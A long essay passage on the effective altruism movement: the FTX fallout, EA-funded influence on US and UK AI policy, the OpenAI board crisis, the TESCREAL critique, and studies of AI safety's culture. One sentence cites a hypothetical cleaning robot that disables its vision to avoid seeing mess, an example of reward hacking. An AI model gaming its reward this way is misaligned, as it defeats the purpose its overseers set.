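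MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried had not embodied the morals of effective altruism, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. The movement's earlier publications support him. *What We Owe the Future* warned against doing harm for a good cause, and in September 2022, two months before the collapse, Karnofsky published an essay on the dangers of trying to maximise anything. Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that November that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Many financiers with no interest in moral philosophy have also committed fraud.

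Expected value reasoning explains Sam Bankman-Fried's taste for huge bets better than it explains the fraud. Effective altruism's published norms prohibited fraud, but they could restrain only someone who accepted them, and the movement's leaders had some reason to doubt that he did.

### The warnings and the investigation

In April 2018 four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In a document that TIME saw, they accused him of gross negligence and misreporting numbers, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to resign, and the executives quit, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

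TIME reports that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky around that time about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, business practices and relationships with subordinates. One person who had raised concerns wrote in an email that MacAskill dismissed them as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, said that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the centre would not tell TIME why.

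Some of TIME's sources were anonymous, and Bouscal was a close friend of Mac Aulay, whom some EA leaders distrusted after disputes at the centre. None of those who gave warnings had predicted a fraud on this scale or reported a specific crime. Investors such as Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan also missed it, despite having professional staff to vet their investments. Cowen argued that people who could not foresee the danger to their own fund might be poor at foreseeing dangers to humanity. But fraudsters hide what they are doing, so failing to spot one is weak evidence about someone's ability to judge published research on pandemics or AI.

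But the leaders had information about Bankman-Fried's character that most investors lacked. Gideon Lewis-Kraus concluded in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* that they could not have known FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore warnings. Recommending him to others is harder to defend than taking his money. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to him as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

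MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned from the law firm Mintz in December 2022. A year later, Effective Ventures announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the organization knew about the fraud. It did not publish the full report. The finding addressed the most serious accusation, which TIME had not made, but did not settle how leaders had handled the warnings. MacAskill published his reflections in April 2024, but readers had no independent account to compare them with.

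### What kind of criticism a movement can hear

In July 2022 Scott Alexander had argued that movements often welcome sweeping criticism because no one in particular has to act on it. He wrote that psychiatrists at a conference will happily agree that their whole field is racist or serves capitalism, but are much less comfortable with a complaint about something they would have to change, such as charging patients for missed appointments. He added that large changes usually begin with specific complaints. For example, physicists had reason to look beyond Newton's theory because it could not account for details such as the orbit of Mercury.

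*Doing EA Better*, an anonymous essay of some 20,000 words published in January 2023, argued nearly the opposite. About ten effective altruists wrote it, most of it before FTX collapsed. They said the movement welcomed "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate a charity 12% higher, and resisted "deep" ones that questioned its basic methods or its leaders.

Much of the essay is about power. Open Philanthropy had funded almost every major EA organisation, and a few people, above all MacAskill, sat on many of the boards. Luke Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 for Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $500,000 less than two years later, the first part of more than $14 million. The essay uses his career to show how closely funders and recipients were connected, but does not accuse him of wrongdoing. In 2019 a separate EA fund disclosed grants to its grantmakers' friends and housemates, and then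 apparently stopped publishing such disclosures.

The essay also says that members mistook seniority for expertise. On the EA Forum, some senior users' votes counted up to 16 times as much as a newcomer's, and the site hid comments with low scores. Bankman-Fried gave long interviews on subjects from AI safety to theories of history, although his only distinction was making a great deal of money.

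These facts show that power was concentrated, but the claim that funders punished dissent rests mainly on the anonymous members' own experience, much like the fears Cremer and Kemp reported. When a reader asked the members for one good deep critique that the movement had failed to consider properly, their best example was an entry in the 2022 criticism contest that warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires, including Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize, which proves little because most entries won none, but its subject was awkward for a contest whose prize money came from the Future Fund.

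Alexander's account fits the warnings about Bankman-Fried better in one respect, because the warnings were specific and asked leaders to act. But they also challenged a powerful member, which *Doing EA Better* counts as a mark of deep criticism. How abstract a criticism is may matter less than whether an important person would lose money or status if it were accepted.

### The reforms that followed

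*Doing EA Better* proposed equal votes on the forum, experiments in making grant decisions collectively, and assemblies of randomly chosen members. These measures might have exposed leaders to more disagreement, but members who had never heard the 2018 warnings could not have voted on them. Independent directors, a safe way to report misconduct and a written rule for investigating donors would have addressed the failure more directly.

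*Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, 2023) describes a review led by Wise from the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, Ozzie Gooen from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and Sam Donald from Open Philanthropy, with advice from about a dozen others. The project produced guidance on boards and whistleblowing but could not require any organisation to follow it, and two of its three leaders worked for institutions that critics wanted to reform.

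The larger changes came at Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards in 2023. It agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX's charities in 2022, and began turning its projects into separate organisations, which reduced the overlap between boards. But no major funder gave the movement's members control over its grant decisions, and the loss of FTX's money made the movement more dependent on Open Philanthropy until new money arrived from the AI industry.

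### Morale and reputation

Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in December 2022, weeks after the collapse. Their average satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. About half said the crisis had made them concerned about the movement's central organisations or their leaders, and roughly 30% had lost substantial trust in its public figures. Most still trusted EA organisations. People who had already left in disgust were less likely to answer, so the survey may understate the damage.

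A year later, Labenz (2023), in *EA is good, actually*, still described heartbreak over the fraud's victims and over projects that would now never happen. Surveys found that only a few per cent of Americans knew what effective altruism was, so most of the public had no existing opinion of it to change. The damage was probably greater among journalists, officials and potential donors, few of whom appear in surveys of the general public.

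### Wenar's obituary and Chappell's reply

In March 2024 the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar published *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* in Wired. He treated Bankman-Fried as an extreme case of a confidence he also saw in the movement's work on poverty. Like some economists, he warned that aid can weaken public services and prop up bad governments. He added that it can attract thieves. Wenar complained that GiveWell advertised the lives its charities saved far more prominently than the people they might harm. He thought helpers should be accountable to the people they affect, and he contrasted distant donors with a friend who had lived among the Indonesian villagers he was helping.

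Chappell replied that Wenar had misled readers with true statements. Someone who lists the real side effects of vaccines without mentioning how many lives they save may discourage people from getting vaccinated. In the same way, Chappell argued, donors learn little from a list of aid's possible harms unless it also compares them with the benefits. GiveWell does adjust its estimates for some harms, and Wenar did not show that these harms outweighed the good its recommended charities do.

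Wenar's point about accountability doesn't depend on that comparison. A patient harmed by a doctor can complain to a regulator or go to court, but a villager harmed by a foreign charity usually has no such remedy, even if the charity saves many more people than it hurts. The same is true of most foreign aid, the large majority of which has nothing to do with effective altruism.

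## Reporting on influence over AI policy, 2023 and 2024

Wenar objected that distant donors do not answer to the people they affect. In 2023 journalists began to raise a similar objection to the work that effective altruists were funding in Washington, London and the universities. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, politicians wanted advice about AI, and Open Philanthropy had spent years funding people who could give it.

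### Horizon's fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon, Politico's technology lobbying reporter, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had trained them and helped them find posts. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's work on AI legislation, relied on three other senators, each of whom had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers, had one who came straight from OpenAI. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) took the story as evidence that Silicon Valley was trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside".

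Public records confirm the funding and many of the placements. Open Philanthropy lists $2,869,940 for the first group in 2022 and names the 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, and five went to government, including one to the office of Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three senators. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, 11 funders gave Horizon $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, and another $14 million came through two organisations that pass on other people's donations, so the filings do not show whose money it was.

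Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows took about ten weeks of part-time training, talked to possible hosts, and worked full time for a year or two, mostly for $105,000 a year. He said Horizon took no policy positions, left the work to fellows and their hosts, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on biotechnology research in Russia, and one had helped run the government's free Covid test programme.

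This range of work counts against the idea that Horizon trained its fellows to talk about extinction. But a donor who likes the people a programme attracts does not need to ask it to promote particular policies. Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship as part of its work on AI risk and pandemics, and presumably expected that having more officials with those skills would make a difference.

There is little evidence of what fellows contributed to legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One fellow's published profile describes work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls", the limits on selling advanced chips to China that many effective altruists favour. Many national security hawks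 with no interest in effective altruism also want these controls. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for such chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

### RAND and the executive order

In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told an effective altruism conference in 2017 that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" for the movement and that even fairly junior posts could "wield incredible influence".

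RAND received about $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023), $10.5 million of it came in October, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He divided that sum among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. Biden also signed the order in October, so that grant came too late to have paid for much of the drafting, but the rest of the money had come in April.

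The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a hostile letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, its senior Republican. Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. That section required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on testing whether AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also required developers to report on their most powerful models to the Commerce Department, as Senator Reed's office (2024) explained in a letter on AI and catastrophic risk.

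Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. This match is weaker evidence of RAND's influence if the White House was likely to adopt the recommendations anyway. If each had an independent 90% chance of being adopted without RAND's help, there would be a 53% chance of all six appearing in the order. If each had a 50% chance, that figure would be less than 2%. The White House had already persuaded seven AI companies in July to promise tests for biological and cyber risks, so at least some of these ideas were circulating before the testimony.

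RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in the order, but that its researchers had given technical advice when policymakers asked for it. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had told staff before the order came out that RAND's analyses had informed a forthcoming executive action. Nobody disputes that RAND contributed, but there is disagreement about how much and whether Open Philanthropy's money played a part. RAND's researchers did not all share the worry about sudden catastrophe. At a panel described in a RAND newsletter, one feared a slow loss of human agency and another feared growing inequality.

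Cruz claimed that the order protected established AI companies from new competitors. But its main reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any model was then known to have used. In the short run, this put the burden on the few companies rich enough to train such models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### From a grant to a legal text

The reporting suggested that a donor's money could shape the law through an organisation it funds. The organisation's people would gain access to policymakers and give advice that reflects what the donor wants, and policymakers would then write that advice into law.

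| Link | Horizon's fellows in Congress | RAND and the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| A donor pays the organisation | Documented in grant records and tax filings | Documented in grant records |
| Its people reach policymakers | Documented in lists of fellows and hosts | Documented, and RAND confirms it |
| They give advice the donor would like | Documented in one fellow's profile, on export controls | Likely, given the recommendations to the Senate |
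| Policymakers put the advice into a legal text | Not shown | Reported by Politico and supported by the matching recommendations |
| The text would have been different without the grant | Not shown | Not shown |

*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) covers a third case, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Matheny, its founding director, joined the White House in 2021 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the chip export controls. He had far more power than a fellow on a one-year placement, so this is better evidence of influence than anything known about Horizon. But the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for his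 government work.

Buchanan replied that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper itself pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them. If that was the case here, the grants did not change anyone's mind, but they may still have helped people with one set of views build careers and be available when the government was hiring.

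Cruz made similar claims about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), NIST cited the group several times in its guidance on the misuse of AI, and Cruz thought the group should register as a foreign agent. Citations clearly link research to policy, but officials would also cite the group if its research were simply useful. Separating the network's influence from the usefulness of its research would require comparing offices that took fellows or advice from the network with similar offices that didn't, which none of the reporters tried.

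### Other people's fellows and lobbyists

Effective altruist groups were not the only outside funders of government staff, and the practice was not new. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, discussed Politico's earlier finding that a philanthropic group run by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid people working in the White House science office. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. Other groups teach current congressional staff. R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers them six weeks on AI "through a market-oriented lens".

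Technology companies also spent much more on lobbying than the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year. In 2023, Meta spent $19.2 million and Amazon $17.8 million, according to Axios' *2023 tech lobbying in review* (2024). These figures are hard to compare, partly because nobody knows how much of the companies' lobbying concerned AI, as Henshall (2024) notes in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*. Fellows also work inside the office and may draft briefings that lobbyists can only try to influence from outside.

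The results in Congress were closer to what the companies wanted than to what supporters of strict rules wanted. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* quotes lawmakers and lobbyists who judged the industry's campaign a success because bills to regulate AI had made so little progress. Horizon's fellows had not brought about the licensing system, though Politico's readers might have expected them to.

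Cruz had a stronger case on disclosure. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, he complained that agencies don't have to report staff on loan from outside organisations to the government's personnel office. Lobbyists, by contrast, have to file regular public reports. Schmidt and others did the same thing, which is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists behaved unusually, but not to the concern that the public should know who pays for its officials.

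One commenter on the EA Forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* cited a different worry about the strategy. The activist Holly Elmore had complained that the movement's institutions avoided funding public campaigns to pause AI because such campaigns could reduce their influence. On this view, access to powerful people had made the movement more cautious in what it asked for, which is nearly the opposite of Bordelon's concern.

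### London and the campuses

Laurie Clarke reported something similar about Britain in Politico Europe in September 2023. Rishi Sunak's government had published a plan for light regulation in March. By the autumn it had a £100 million AI taskforce and was preparing a summit on the most advanced systems. The taskforce was led by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned about a race to "God-like AI". Clarke linked people and groups around the taskforce to effective altruism. One of the taskforce's early partners was the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded.

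Those links are real, but Sunak was also hearing the same warnings from elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). In May, Sunak met Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. That month, hundreds of researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement on the risk of extinction. With so many influences in a few months, it is impossible to tell from the timing which of them changed the government's mind. The guest list for the November summit is better evidence of whose concerns mattered. Before the summit, more than 100 unions, charities and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the workers and communities most affected by AI had been shut out.

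In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post described how the same concerns spread among students, with Stanford as her main example. She reported that Open Philanthropy offered student organisers as much as $80,000 a year, plus health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses. *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, on the EA Forum, says the article also discussed whether extinction from AI is plausible in the near future.

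Payments of this size gave students a reason to take up the cause and stay in it. The students may still have been sincere, since someone already worried about AI would also want the job. A researcher could measure the effect of the money by comparing universities that received it with similar ones that applied and narrowly missed out. Academics later studied this kind of field-building, but mostly through interviews and documents.

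### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four had close ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain and was an adjunct researcher at RAND. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

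The directors gave no details, and many journalists and investors explained the dismissal as an attempt by believers in AI doom to stop a successful company. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Several facts made this explanation plausible. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky had taken a seat on its board. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, which angered Altman. After dismissing him, the directors approached Anthropic about a merger. FTX had collapsed only a year before, so readers already associated effective altruists with bad judgement.

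More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

Later accounts focused mainly on Altman's honesty. In a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. Two books published in 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, report that Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had collected examples of Altman's behaviour. Sutskever confirmed much of this under oath that October, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and drew much of its evidence from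 Murati.

A law firm that OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal reported in March 2024 that it was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also judged that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. OpenAI had an interest in that verdict, and Toner had an interest in defending her decision, but trust is the main issue in both accounts.

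Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, and the central complaint came from Altman's own executives. Effective altruism may still have affected how seriously the two directors took that complaint, since someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason to worry when the person building it misleads the board about safety. If so, their beliefs contributed to the firing, but much less than the press claimed in the first week.

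### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Bordelon's articles repeated a complaint that researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had been making for some time. They argue that fear of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as when a biased program rejects a job applicant or a company uses writers' work without paying. Companies might welcome this, since a rule about a hypothetical future system costs them less than a rule about the product they sell now.

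Whether fear of extinction displaces attention to present harms depends on how attention is measured. A legislature might hold 10 hearings on AI in one year, nine of them on present harms. The next year, fear of extinction might raise the total to 30, with 18 on present harms. Critics could point to displacement because the share of hearings on present harms fell from 90% to 60%, while defenders could reply that the number of those hearings doubled.

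Biden's order partly supports the defenders. It also had sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, so RAND's help with Section 4 did not keep the order from addressing present harms. An advocate could still say that those other sections would have been stronger if officials had spent less time on reporting rules for future models.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge in a paper published in 2025. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern in every group. This is good evidence that the public doesn't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. It is weaker evidence about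 politicians, whose time is limited, or about foundations with a fixed budget.

Erich Grunewald looked at some of those other measures in an essay on the EA Forum in December 2023. He found little sign that search interest, legislation, funding or the online followings of researchers who study present harms had suffered from the new attention to extinction. He was writing from inside the movement, and trends over a few months can't show how much attention present harms would have received otherwise.

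Critics have continued to make this charge despite these findings. In a May 2026 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the participants complained that a speaker mentioned data centres and labour only in asides before returning to "doomerism". Time in a single speech is limited, so talking about extinction does leave less of it for other subjects.

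## Academic studies of the network, 2023 to 2025

Reporters had covered the network's money and people, and academic researchers also asked where its ideas came from and how its members decide what they know. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres wrote a genealogy of the ideas, which can explain how a belief reached someone by tracing it through the people who held it earlier. Others did something closer to fieldwork, which is needed to find out what people do with their beliefs. They interviewed members or studied their forums, forecasts and prizes.

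### Seven ideologies under one name

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. They wanted to explain why companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. In the abstract, they argue that engineers can test whether a system with a specific use is safe, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI. They trace the wish to build it anyway to seven movements whose initials spell TESCREAL. The table, based on Globaia's digest of the paper, lists some of the people they connect with each movement.

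| Ideology | Central idea | People |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a break in human history | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
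| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | Donors should find and fund whatever does the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Bostrom |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord |

Bostrom appears in four rows and Yudkowsky in three. Both were active in the 1990s among the Extropians, the first organised transhumanists, and later founded or led institutions that worked on existential risk. Gebru and Torres cite such overlaps, and a shared hope for a technological utopia, as evidence that the seven movements belong together.

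Transhumanism is the link to eugenics. Huxley, a biologist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Eugenicists in the first wave, which began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had made it possible in theory to change people's traits within a single generation. Gebru and Torres count the people who hope to do this as the second wave.

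They also argue that the old prejudices survived. They cite Bostrom's 1996 email, some members' support for Charles Murray's work, and a widespread preoccupation with IQ. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than intelligent ones, among existential risks. Carla Cremer reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring people that would take points from someone with an average IQ of 100. It also gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change and high scores to those who worked on AI.

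### Whether seven movements make one

The argument depends on who counts as a "TESCREAList". In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres first defines the term as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone with links to more than one. Under the looser definition, the 28% of LessWrong users who called themselves effective altruists in the 2023 survey are all TESCREALists, even if they don't want to live forever, settle other planets or change anyone's genes. The stricter definition requires endorsing at least four of the seven, and nobody has counted how many people do.

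The first and last movements can also differ greatly even if each overlaps heavily with the next. Suppose that 60% of the people in each movement had belonged to the one before it, regardless of their other memberships. Fewer than 5% of longtermists would then have belonged to all seven. Leaders such as Bostrom were in several movements at once, so they have much more in common than this. But leaders also leave the most writing, and a genealogy that relies on it can make a movement look more uniform than it is.

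In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (Asterisk, 2024), Brennan accepts that the label “TESCREAL” describes a real similarity. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars, even though Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like believers in liberal democracy to a medieval peasant.

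Brennan objects that Torres treats the background assumptions of a conversation as beliefs that everyone in it holds. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The objection is a fair one to make about the Truthdig essay, in which Torres describes the ideologies as "forming a single entity extended across time". A commenter under *the tescreal bungle*, the EA Forum's copy of Brennan's essay, thought Torres had since tried to be more careful.

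The TESCREAList label also has little predictive use, because it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI, and Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Torres answers that the two camps want the same utopia and disagree about the odds of reaching it. This describes Yudkowsky and Andreessen fairly well, but not someone who fears AI because it might kill people alive now.

Torres had warned that longtermists might justify terrible acts. Brennan replies that members of these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become monstrous, but admits that they find it hard to give a principled rule for when to do so. Brennan also thinks much of the dispute is about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, which would make climate change a huge priority for any longtermist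 who didn't think AI was more dangerous.

### Whether descent from eugenics matters

An obvious objection is that the genealogy commits the genetic fallacy. Galton developed the statistical idea of correlation, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, did much to establish the randomised experiment. Both GiveWell and researchers who test hiring software for discrimination against Black applicants use these methods without adopting Fisher's views about who should have children.

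This reply doesn't address the claim that eugenic attitudes persist, which needs present-day evidence. Gebru and Torres offer some, of uneven quality. The scoring system is their best example because an institution devised it, although Cremer described a test, not an established policy. Bostrom's remark about fertility is weaker evidence. One EA Forum commenter noted that he listed the risk but didn't consider it very important, and another pointed out that someone cataloguing every possible threat will include some implausible ones.

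Whether transhumanism is a form of eugenics depends on what was wrong with eugenics. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Transhumanists usually want adults to choose for themselves and parents to choose for their children, so people who think coercion was the main wrong will see a sharp break, while those who object to ranking lives by ability will see continuity. A commenter on Brennan's essay suggested that mild support for genetic enhancement is common among analytic philosophers but horrifies many people elsewhere in the humanities. Another mentioned the novelist Iain M. Banks, a socialist who imagined a society that uses genetic modification freely and has abolished racial and gender hierarchy.

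The claim that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI is harder to establish. Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but points out that Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and that Elon Musk helped start OpenAI. Believers therefore helped create both companies. But the scientists who founded AI research at Dartmouth College in 1956 already hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear that such machines might escape control to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The philosopher Seth Lazar has complained that the TESCREAL account ignores these parts of AI's history.

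Gebru and Torres say that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though many people in it do not subscribe to them. That may be true, since founders and donors can set a direction that employees follow for other reasons. But if so, interviews with those employees could hardly count against the theory. A fairer test would compare the goals of companies whose founders held these views with those of companies whose founders did not.

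### How a field builds itself

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), published in the same issue of First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues asked how people concerned about AI risk had formed a community and kept it going. An epistemic culture is the practices a group uses to produce knowledge and decide what counts as knowing. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, who work in very different ways.

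Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and researchers on existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four areas where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, the practices that attract members and those that produce research reinforce each other.

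They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the danger, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Because the community supplies the student's friends, career plan and reading, it is hard to tell which of these persuaded the student.

The forums also influence who counts as an expert. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, new members of the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, need "significant trust" from existing members. They can earn it by posting good work on LessWrong, but working on alignment professionally is not enough. Academic journals also depend on insiders, but an editor can send a stranger's paper to reviewers who have never heard of its author.

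Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy is a well-known forecast from the community. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using several comparisons with biology. One was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. Another was all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about 10⁴¹. She weighted each comparison and estimated when developers could afford that much computing power. Her median date for such an AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

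Those two comparisons differ by seventeen powers of ten. If the computing power that developers can afford grew tenfold every four years, the gap between them would be 68 years, so the result depends heavily on how the comparisons are weighted. The forecast matters to a study of epistemic culture because a funder's own analyst produced the date, and both the funder and people planning their careers could then rely on it.

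Research papers can carry a concern beyond the community. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discusses a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded only for a clean floor may knock over a vase in its way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its vision. Engineers can work on such problems without believing that AI might end the world, which makes it easier for them to join the field.

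The boundary of AI safety as a field is uncertain. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on biased hiring software. They argue that people in the field often talk in ways that conflict with this view, because many of them define their subject by catastrophes that future systems might cause.

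The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, announced in September 2022, is a useful test of whether prizes reward agreement. The fund's staff put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if people built AGI, and offered $1.5 million to anyone who moved their estimate below 3% or above 75%. A 15% chance is odds of 3:17. A sceptic could in principle win with weaker evidence, because reaching 3% meant cutting those odds by a factor of about 6, while reaching 75% meant multiplying them by 17.

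The prize ended when FTX collapsed, but Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023. One of its two first prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates showed financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. These contests do not fit the idea that donors simply pay people to agree with them, though in both cases the funder chose the questions and the judges.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine other communities in depth, so they cannot say how unusual this one is. Economists also circulate working papers before peer review, and mathematicians have long offered prizes. It is less common for one donor to be so important to every part of the process. Open Philanthropy helped fund 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, employed Cotra and ran the 2023 contest.

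### Numbers that their users doubt

The community appears less confident in interviews than in its publications. Taillandier and two colleagues combined three earlier studies, on tropical diseases, cultured meat and the history of transhumanism. Those studies drew on 177 interviews, and the researchers added 40 more for their joint paper. They also read policy documents, archives and media coverage, and one of the earlier studies included years of observation among people working on cultured meat.

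The researchers used the term "philanthropic metric work" for the way effective altruists build and use tools that put different causes on one scale. Max Dalton's decision to count malaria as a neglected disease is an example. This work can include randomised trials, back-of-the-envelope estimates and interviews with experts. The researchers were interested in what people must decide before such tools can produce a ranking, and who gets to decide.

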